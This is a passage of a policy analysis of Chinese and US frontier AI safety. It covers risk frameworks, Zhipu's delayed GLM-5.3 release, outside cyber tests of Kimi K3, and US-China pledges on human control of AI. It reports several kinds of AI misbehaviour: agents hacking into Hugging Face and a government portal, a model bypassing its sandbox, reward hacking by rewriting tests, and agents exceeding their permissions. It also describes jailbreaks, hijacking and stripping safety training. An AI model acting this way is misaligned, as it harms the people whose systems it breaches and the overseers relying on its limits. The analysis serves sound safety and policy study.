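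The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published policies, none of them from a Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a worksheet for the institute's AI Safety Index, compares eight developers with the European Union's code of practice for AI. It lists a risk framework for each of the five American companies and none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. It does not cover Moonshot or Xiaomi. Unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, Zhipu had signed in Seoul, but a year and a half later it apparently still had not published the framework it promised.

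### Yellow lines and red lines

The most detailed Chinese plan for handling dangerous models is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research laboratory, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. A second version followed a year later. The plan is separate from the regulators' similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Zhipu added a companion for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends practices for developers but does not commit any company, including Zhipu, to following them.

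A red line in this scheme is an outcome that nobody should accept. The second version sets red lines for five risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical hazards, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a red line. Testers place each model in one of three zones, and the zone determines what the developer should do next.

| Zone | If the developer keeps the model on its own servers | If the developer wants to publish the weights |
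|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard precautions | Publish in full, with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Deploy only with authorization and stronger safeguards, such as identity checks and filters on requests and answers | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers, or offer the model as a service while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment until the risk falls | Suspend or postpone the release |

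Suppose a new model is good at breaking into computers. If the developer keeps it on its own servers, testers can judge it with its filters and monitoring switched on. If the developer plans to publish the weights, Tse and colleagues want testers to first retrain the model for harm, as a capable criminal would, and base its zone on how that version performs without filters or monitoring. A model that would be green if kept on the developer's servers may therefore be yellow if its weights are published.

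Testers also have to consider where people will use the model, who might abuse it and how well society could cope. A risk becomes unacceptable when capability, users and setting together outweigh society's resilience. A model that is too dangerous this year might be acceptable next year, once hospitals and banks have fixed the flaws it can exploit. This approach is sensible, but it relies on an overall judgment rather than a score. The company making that judgment may also want to release the model, and it loses nothing by being optimistic about society's resilience.

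Shanghai AI Laboratory has applied its own framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of frontier models in seven risk areas. Every model was rated green or yellow, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The 2026 edition updates the tests for five risks, including deception and self-replication, and adds 17 harder cyberattack scenarios. Deception and self-replication are close to the center of the alignment problem, so at least one state-backed institution is testing for alignment problems.

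### A two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced its GLM-5.3 model and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Zhipu was partly responsible for the model's hacking risk. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments.

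Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against 78% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the results, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Selected security partners received the model first. Zhipu also said it had added filters for risky requests, monitoring, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

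IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Zhipu published the weights about two weeks later, as promised. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is well placed to know, but Concordia AI later wrote the open-weight framework with Zhipu, and that framework cites the release as a good example.

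Zhipu's two-week delay is evidence that a Chinese developer will give up some time for safety. But two weeks is short, and the story of a model too capable to release immediately was excellent publicity in the meantime. The delay was also meant to guard against misuse by hackers, not misalignment.

Anthropic then ran its own tests, described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. The testers could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. They also altered the weights to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, and this "abliterated" version could still do most of its normal work. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws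 into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it benefits if people fear open ones. But anyone with the right equipment can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, whereas most claims AI companies make about each other can't be checked this way.

### What publishing the weights does to the cost of alignment

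A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests, close the accounts of people who abuse it, and fix a fault for every user at once. It loses these abilities if it publishes the weights, as Zhipu acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3.

The remaining safeguard is the training inside the model, which is easy to undo. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few harmful examples were enough to remove a model's safety training. Attackers can get the model itself to write these examples. Developers can also try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. The gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them also widens as models get larger.

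Suppose 1,000 people want to use a model for crime. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, its safeguards stop 95% of them, and 50 succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, one skilled person can strip the safeguards and upload the result, and the other 999 can download it. The developer then gets much less protection for the same money, so it has less reason to pay for safeguards.

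Some precautions still work after a developer publishes its model. According to Tse and colleagues, the most durable is probably removing dangerous material from the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Studies have found that this does not harm performance on unrelated tasks. But the developer has to decide to do it before training begins, and may have to give up a skill that customers want. Zhipu did the opposite by training GLM-5.3 to be good at dangerous cybersecurity skills.

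Zhipu also still has some control through the licence. IlSoftware.it reports that companies offering GLM-5.3 as a service need a security review by Zhipu once their revenue passes a set threshold. This may influence a large cloud provider, but a criminal will ignore it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu released the smaller Flash model, the one that built an attack for $20.40, under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions.

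Most of these examples concern misuse. Someone who removes a model's refusals may end up with a model that is well aligned with its new owner. The effect of open weights on alignment itself is less obvious. Honest users don't want a deceptive or disobedient model, so good alignment training keeps much of its value after the weights are published. But researchers have found that retraining a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training, so users can undo some of it by accident. The developer also can't make anyone install a correction. If 1,000 businesses run an agent that has learned to exceed its permissions, and 600 of them install the repaired version, the other 400 still have the fault and the developer may not know who they are.

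Tse and colleagues do not count loss of control among the risks of open weights because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their document, which describes safety training that fades, faults that spread to every product built on a model, and developers that cannot see what their models are doing. When a model is published, the kind of monitoring that OpenAI now requires happens only if the user sets it up.

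Open weights also make some safety work possible, because researchers can examine a model's internals and check a developer's claims. Hugging Face used Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the American models it asked for help refused. Openness also helps attackers. Axios mentions a finding that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

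Whether a release is worth the risk depends partly on what is already available. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well behind them. Many Chinese models would qualify for the lighter measures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* reports.

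The rule works badly when access to the most capable models is restricted. Mythos Preview's capabilities were not freely available, so an open model that matched them added a lot of risk. Tse and colleagues also admit that small increases in risk add up. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5%, each will look acceptable compared with the last, but the total will rise by 63%.

### What outside testers found

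CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models more thoroughly than almost any other outside body. It works for a rival government whose stated aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its choice of tests reflects American concerns. Its results are still useful because it publishes its methods and some of its findings favor the Chinese developers.

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and to hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Hijacking is a failure of what *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* calls resistance. Being easy to hijack would be a serious weakness in an agent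 that ran a supply network and read messages from strangers.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. One of their tests was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
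|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model took full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | not reported | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately built a route through it. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark.

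More important for safety, no built-in safeguard stopped Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks. The table can't show whether the American models' safeguards would have stopped them, because the testers had switched those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. The study also provides no evidence about whether Kimi K3 would attack a network without being asked. The British test in August, in which a Moonshot model bypassed its sandbox, is a better clue to that.

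Moonshot may have responded, since Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that Kimi had curbed cyber offense. The same newsletter described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from reward hacking (earning a reward in training without doing the task properly), which is alignment work in the narrow sense. DeepSeek also opened some of its safety work to outside reviewers when it published its paper on the R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. Tse and colleagues cite that paper's warning that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to criminals.

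Concordia AI runs the main Chinese effort to track these risks over time. It gives each model a risk index that weighs dangerous abilities against safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, from an early round, reports that the highest index reached by any model had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures are based on the riskiest model so far and can never fall, so they are a poor measure of the average developer. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed low-risk in every area, whereas the risk indices of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models had spiked early and then declined.

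In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, though part of the rise may come from new tests, since it had just introduced a new version of its monitoring platform. The May finding deserves more attention. Developers seem to be getting better at stopping bad users but not at making the model itself behave as intended, as one would expect if misuse is what embarrasses them.

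### Are Western developers more careful?

On paper, Western companies have promised and done more than Chinese ones. They wrote most of the 12 policies on METR's list. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, and these limits are permanent, whereas Zhipu's lasted two weeks. OpenAI's pause in training was also a much bigger sacrifice than any that a Chinese developer has publicly described.

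But Western promises are uneven too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' safety frameworks differ in their thresholds, in how often companies test, and in whether a company would delete a dangerous model or only pause work on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the published frameworks low scores and says their measures against loss of control are underdeveloped. OpenAI's framework also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

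The fairest comparison is between developers that publish weights. Before releasing an open-weight model in 2025, OpenAI retrained it for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Tse and colleagues now call this test a necessary step. If Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot published the results of such a test with each major release, much of the difference between them and their Western competitors would disappear.

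### What the companies' conduct says about the state

A careful Chinese company may be responding to officials, customers or a shortage of chips, or it may be copying American companies. We would learn much about the government's own willingness to make sacrifices for alignment only if the company were responding to officials.

If state pressure were the main cause, companies would work hardest on whatever officials check. There is some sign of this. Concordia AI counted 302 AI services registered under the government's content rules by the end of 2024. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its successor attempted cyberattacks on request. Moonshot had apparently put much more effort into censoring answers in Chinese, the language regulators read, than into preventing hacking. But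 the censorship could also come from already censored Chinese training data, which would require no effort from Moonshot. Stronger evidence of state pressure would be several companies adopting the same new test within weeks of an official request.

Companies have a commercial reason to fix alignment faults that customers notice. DeepSeek's work against reward hacking fits this motive well, because customers don't want an agent that rewrites a program's tests instead of fixing the program. To tell whether companies are motivated by commercial interest or by concern about control, we would need to know what they spend on faults that customers never see, such as an agent exceeding its permissions while still delivering good work.

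A shortage of chips would explain why a company runs few tests, since each test uses computing power that could go into training or serving customers. It would also help explain the popularity of open weights, which let others pay to run the model. But writing a safety framework takes almost no computing power, so the shortage can't explain why Chinese companies were missing from METR's list. It would be informative to see whether a company that obtains more chips uses any for safety tests.

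Of the possible explanations for Chinese developers' caution, imitation has the most evidence. The alliance's commitments follow the Seoul text. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an early source of the yellow and red lines, presents the yellow line as an extension of safeguards such as Anthropic's scaling policy. Zhipu's staged release resembled Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations access to Mythos. Copying a good precaution is no worse than inventing one, but it makes Chinese practice depend on what Western developers do. If American developers loosened their rules and Chinese developers quickly did the same, imitation would be the most likely explanation for the earlier caution too.

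These causes are hard to separate in a single case. Concordia AI reported Kimi's new limits on cyber offense three months after the British and American test, and two weeks after Chinese ministries proposed restricting exports of AI that is good at hacking. Moonshot could have been reacting to either, or to its customers, and only its internal records would show which.

The GLM-5.3 delay is just as ambiguous. Zhipu presented it as its own decision, but regulators may have asked for it privately. If they did, the state was willing to slow a leading developer, though only by two weeks. If they did not, they let Zhipu publish a model with advanced hacking skills on its own schedule. Shanghai AI Laboratory's spending on tests for deception and self-replication is more direct evidence of what the state will fund. However, testing for a danger requires a much smaller sacrifice than holding back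 a model, and the laboratory has no authority to stop a release.

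## American and Chinese pledges to keep humans in control

Caution is easier for a state if its rival promises to be cautious too. Since 2024 the United States and China have reached three understandings on human control of AI, covering the use of nuclear weapons, the reporting of AI incidents, and major military operations. None of them calls for either country to develop AI more slowly.

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

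Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said afterwards that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary included the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before, and that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement an important first step.

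The statement didn't require either government to change anything. It doesn't define human control or set up inspections, and it covers only the final decision. Suppose one AI system warns of incoming missiles, another ranks the possible responses, and a president has six minutes to choose. A human makes the decision, as promised, but bases it almost entirely on information from software. War on the Rocks also warns about these earlier steps, citing research in which some language models, including DeepSeek's, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

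### Talks and an incident channel, September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of talks on AI safety, but two months later their governments had announced few details (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's dealings with China, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi took up the idea at the White House later that week.

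Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the White House's fact sheet on the meeting. It announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" or SI, the administration's term for advanced AI, with the next meeting due by November. It also announces a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry confirmed both the talks and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

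The channel is the most concrete result of the three understandings, because both governments say they will build the same thing. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A government that never used the channel could therefore claim that nothing serious enough had happened.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This comes closer to alignment than anything else in the three understandings, since a good test for agents that exceed their permissions would be useful in both countries. But it was one official's expectation, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports no matching promise from Beijing.

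### Military decisions, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

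Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, did put other promises in writing that day, in a joint declaration on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the legal immunity of state officials. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published similar versions of it. Its four points do not include AI, so nobody can check Bessent's account of the understanding on AI against an agreed text. The omission doesn't prove that China disputes his account, since Russia was a party to the declaration but not to that understanding.

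The lack of a text matters because Bessent described several different limits. If humans must take part in "any" military decision that AI makes, a drone may not choose its own targets. If AI must not be autonomous in "major" actions, it may still be autonomous in minor ones. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would let AI run an operation once a person had started it. If a general launched 1,000 drones and they spent the next six hours choosing targets by themselves, that would break the rule about "any" decision but comply with the rule about launching. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could easily operate under the rule about launching.

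Bessent also did not say what "involved" means. People were involved at every stage of the spring's close call over the Chinese ship, so the understanding would not have prevented it.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. Eight days later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Straits Times expected the two leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

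Congress could give the American half of the understanding legal force without waiting for China. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human judgment and accountability in military uses of AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but neither has passed.

### How the two governments' accounts differ

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same point, in an official summary |
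| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on SI and a channel for SI incidents | A dialogue and a channel, and "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not be autonomous in major military actions | The two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

The Chinese wording for Washington comes from the government summary quoted in War on the Rocks, and the wording for Shenzhen from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

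China's phrase is broader than Bessent's and closer to the problem of alignment, because it covers a civilian agent that escapes from a laboratory as well as a weapon. But it is also harder to break, because almost any system with an operator and an off switch is arguably under human control. Bessent's version is specific enough that a government could be caught breaking it. If a Chinese drone swarm attacked a ship on its own, Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, and Beijing could answer that its own account contains no such promise.

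The two governments don't agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun later referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The name is unimportant, but the White House seems to have overstated China's agreement on a point that was easy to check, which is a reason to be cautious about an agreement that only an American official has described.

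Both sides may prefer this vagueness. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit and finds that they use "strategic stability" to mean different things. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

### What both governments declined to do

Lawmakers and AI executives had urged Trump to seek a safety framework at the September summit, but he ruled out limits on AI development before the summit began. He wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). He added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Justice Department, which suggests that he would rather prosecute people for harm than restrict AI in advance. Two days later he said that the United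 States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could discover that a company was skimping on alignment, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the company could ignore the auditor's findings. The accord also concerns how companies govern themselves, so it doesn't change the Pentagon's own testing.

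Trump's position had softened a little by November. On the day he met Xi, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. After the trip, Frudd reports, he spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". That condition would rule out most serious slowdowns, because investors value AI companies largely on expected earnings from their next models.

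There is less evidence that Beijing rejected a slowdown. Trump wrote in September that leaving AI where it is was "China's position also", but that is his account of China's view. The two leaders may be closer on the speed of development than headlines such as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggest. In his public remarks at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and serve people's well-being, but he did not offer to slow down or ask Trump to. His government's five-year plan urges the country to seize strategic advantages in AI. Without a statement from Beijing, it is safer to say that China has not proposed a slowdown than that it has refused one.

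### Why a nuclear promise costs less than a slower pace

A leader who promises not to let AI launch nuclear weapons gives up very little, because presidents want to keep that decision for themselves. Kennedy wanted coded locks on nuclear weapons for the same reason. A side that secretly broke the promise would mainly put its own leader's authority at risk. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might still want its missiles to retaliate automatically, but for most purposes, keeping the promise is in each side's interest whatever the other does.

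A promise to train AI more slowly is different because each side would gain by breaking it. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, roughly the gap that American testers found for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and both countries agree to stop training larger models for six months. If both comply, the gap stays at eight months. If only the United States complies, its lead shrinks to about two months, and if only China complies, the lead grows to about fourteen. Even if China trusts the United States to comply, it has a reason to refuse the pause, because it would remain eight months behind throughout.

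A nuclear promise is probably harder to verify than one about very large AI training runs, so verification doesn't seem to explain the difference. Outsiders can't inspect the software in a command bunker, whereas a very large training run needs enormous amounts of electricity and many advanced chips, which are difficult to hide. Verification matters less for the nuclear promise because neither side has much reason to cheat.

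The two promises also affect different people at home. No company's share price depends on whether AI can launch a missile, but a slowdown would cost developers, chip makers and their investors a great deal of money and deny generals a new capability they expect to need.

### What the pledges can do

War on the Rocks assesses the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up permanent centers to reduce nuclear risks, and they later extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference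 in the American election.

An AI channel could help in much the same way. OpenAI's agents have already hacked into an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials would have seen an attack from American computers and might have assumed that Washington ordered it. A quick message explaining that a company had lost control of its agents and was shutting them down could have prevented retaliation.

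For this to work, American officials have to know about the incident, which depends on the company noticing it and telling them. The Chinese officials also have to believe the message, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Technical details such as the agents' logs would make it more credible, but might reveal how the company's systems work. Trust is already low. Bessent, who proposed the channel, has publicly called Chinese models "dangerous" and linked them to cyberattacks. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it.

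Either side can also abandon confidence-building measures when it needs them most. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced it would stop sharing information on its armed forces under a European agreement. War on the Rocks adds that a break in regular reporting can itself be a warning. If China reported AI incidents every few months and then went silent, American officials would have a reason to ask why.

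The three understandings do not change how much either state spends on alignment, and the Pentagon still ranks its AI projects by speed. The understandings do not require a government to fund alignment research, test systems for longer or keep a system out of service, and they include no inspections to check whether it has done so.

An incident channel could make carelessness slightly more attractive. Suppose the channel in the two-state example prevented some accidents from turning into wars, and so lowered the harm of losing control from 300 to 250. That is below the threshold of 256, so both states would rush. The effect is probably small, because the channel would not reduce the direct damage from a system that nobody can stop. Exchanging test methods could make carelessness less attractive, because seeing a rival's tests can help a state become confident that the rival is being careful.

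### Shared fear or cheap talk?

There is decent evidence that both governments fear losing control of AI. In a 2021 position paper, long before these summits, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, according to War on the Rocks. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. Biden and Trump disagree about most things, but both reached an understanding with Xi on human control. Bessent, one of the administration's tougher officials on China, wanted the talks to cover uncontrollable AI agents, Yeni Şafak reports. Trump announced joint guardrails while technology outages in the United States were causing him political trouble, so these failures may be changing his mind.

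The skeptical case starts from how little the pledges cost. In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's own department helped write the new rule. He said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Trump has also dismissed warnings of catastrophic AI risks as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*

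Both governments have other reasons to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat quoted by Chow, values the dialogue because Washington can learn about China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, including some it might exploit. China can invoke human control to criticize a stronger rival, as its defense ministry did in March when it also objected to the pursuit of "absolute military dominance", according to TRT World. Guo linked the dialogue to giving the United Nations a central role in governing AI, which Trump opposes.

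These explanations are compatible. Leaders can sincerely fear an accidental war, or terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and still see no need to train their own models more slowly. Their conduct fits this view quite well, since they have agreed on risks they can reduce without giving up an advantage. It fits less well with a strong fear of misaligned AI, because reducing that risk would mean accepting delays.

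The incident channel could provide better evidence when one of the two countries first has something embarrassing to report. A government that told its rival about an escaped AI agent before the rival noticed would reveal a weakness in its own laboratories and invite pressure to fix it.

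## Would a government-run AI project spend more on alignment than a company?

Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow AI down, and some Americans want to speed it up with a national program modeled on the Manhattan Project. A government running such a program would make the alignment decisions that companies mostly make now. It would face fewer commercial pressures, but the program's purpose would be to beat a rival.

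### What the commission proposed

In November 2024, all 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners define AGI as AI that at least matches people in every area of thought and surpasses the sharpest minds at every task.

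The commissioners list two steps. Congress would provide money and let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The defense secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defense orders, so a chip maker with more orders than it could fill would have to fill the project's first. The commissioners don't mention safety in either step. They also leave open whether officials would run the research or only pay for it. If officials only pay, the companies keep their current incentives and gain a customer that wants results quickly.

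A government-run AI project could be enormously expensive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put the cost of the original Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, which would now be more than $100 billion. They add that some of the most powerful corporations are already financing their own "AI Manhattan Projects."

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, December 2024) found that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed American military or industrial policy much. Axios (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned to regulate AI companies much. The government has since acted mainly as a customer of these companies in military AI.

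### Money, staff and secrecy

A company that holds back a model for three months loses three months of sales and may permanently lose some customers. A government project has nothing to sell, so it loses less from a delay, but it still has to defend its budget. Managers of the Osprey aircraft program skipped tests to meet a funding deadline, and an AI project that cost $100 billion would have to keep showing Congress results.

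Merging the companies' work could help alignment more than freeing them from market pressure would. If the leading American developer were one month ahead of its closest domestic competitor and eight months ahead of China, it could spend about a month on extra alignment work before the domestic competitor overtook it. If the American developers worked together, they could spend up to eight months. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for alignment depends on developers combining their efforts in roughly this way.

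Officials would still have to choose to give up some of the project's lead to allow more time for alignment work. Merging developers into one project would also remove the variety that comes from competition. Five developers may train their models in five different ways, and one of them may notice a fault that the others have missed. A single project could build the same mistake into every model it makes.

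A government could probably protect its models from theft better than most companies can. This matters for alignment because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, and because theft would shorten the lead that was supposed to give the project time to be careful. But Katzke and Futerman think perfect security is impossible, and they point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Cutting computers off from the internet and watching the staff closely would be expensive and might put off talented researchers, and requiring security clearances would exclude many foreigners. Alignment is a small field, so losing a few dozen specialists could do more harm than a budget cut.

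A president could order the whole project to stop, whereas a company can stop only its own work. But a president could just as easily order the project to skip a test. The choice would depend largely on how close the rival seemed, and the project's own leaders, who would want to keep going, might help make that estimate.

Secrecy would also keep out many of the people who now find faults. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers test models that anyone can pay to use, and California could take OpenAI to court. A classified project could avoid nearly all of this outside scrutiny. It might have inspectors with clearances, but Sandia's engineers also had clearances and still needed outside pressure to get an unsafe missile removed from bombers on alert.

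Military goals would affect how the AI is trained. The project would probably want an AI that can break into enemy networks and mislead enemy commanders. Teaching a model to do these things only on command is harder than not teaching it to do them at all.

Some people on the Manhattan Project took a remote catastrophe seriously. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The quote was published in 1959, long after the test had gone safely, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done at the time. Physicists could also calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, while nobody can do an equally convincing calculation of the risk from superintelligence.

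### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman examine the case for such a project, which depends on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. They quote Aschenbrenner's prediction that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Without that advantage, there is no need to win. The second belief is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Otherwise, there is no reason to think that China is racing. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either belief, but they argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to go badly.

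One danger is war. If China's leaders share these beliefs, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may attack before it succeeds. Washington could avoid this in only three ways:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing.
- The project might stay secret, but it would need huge data centers and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
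- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes the problem worse, because the United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

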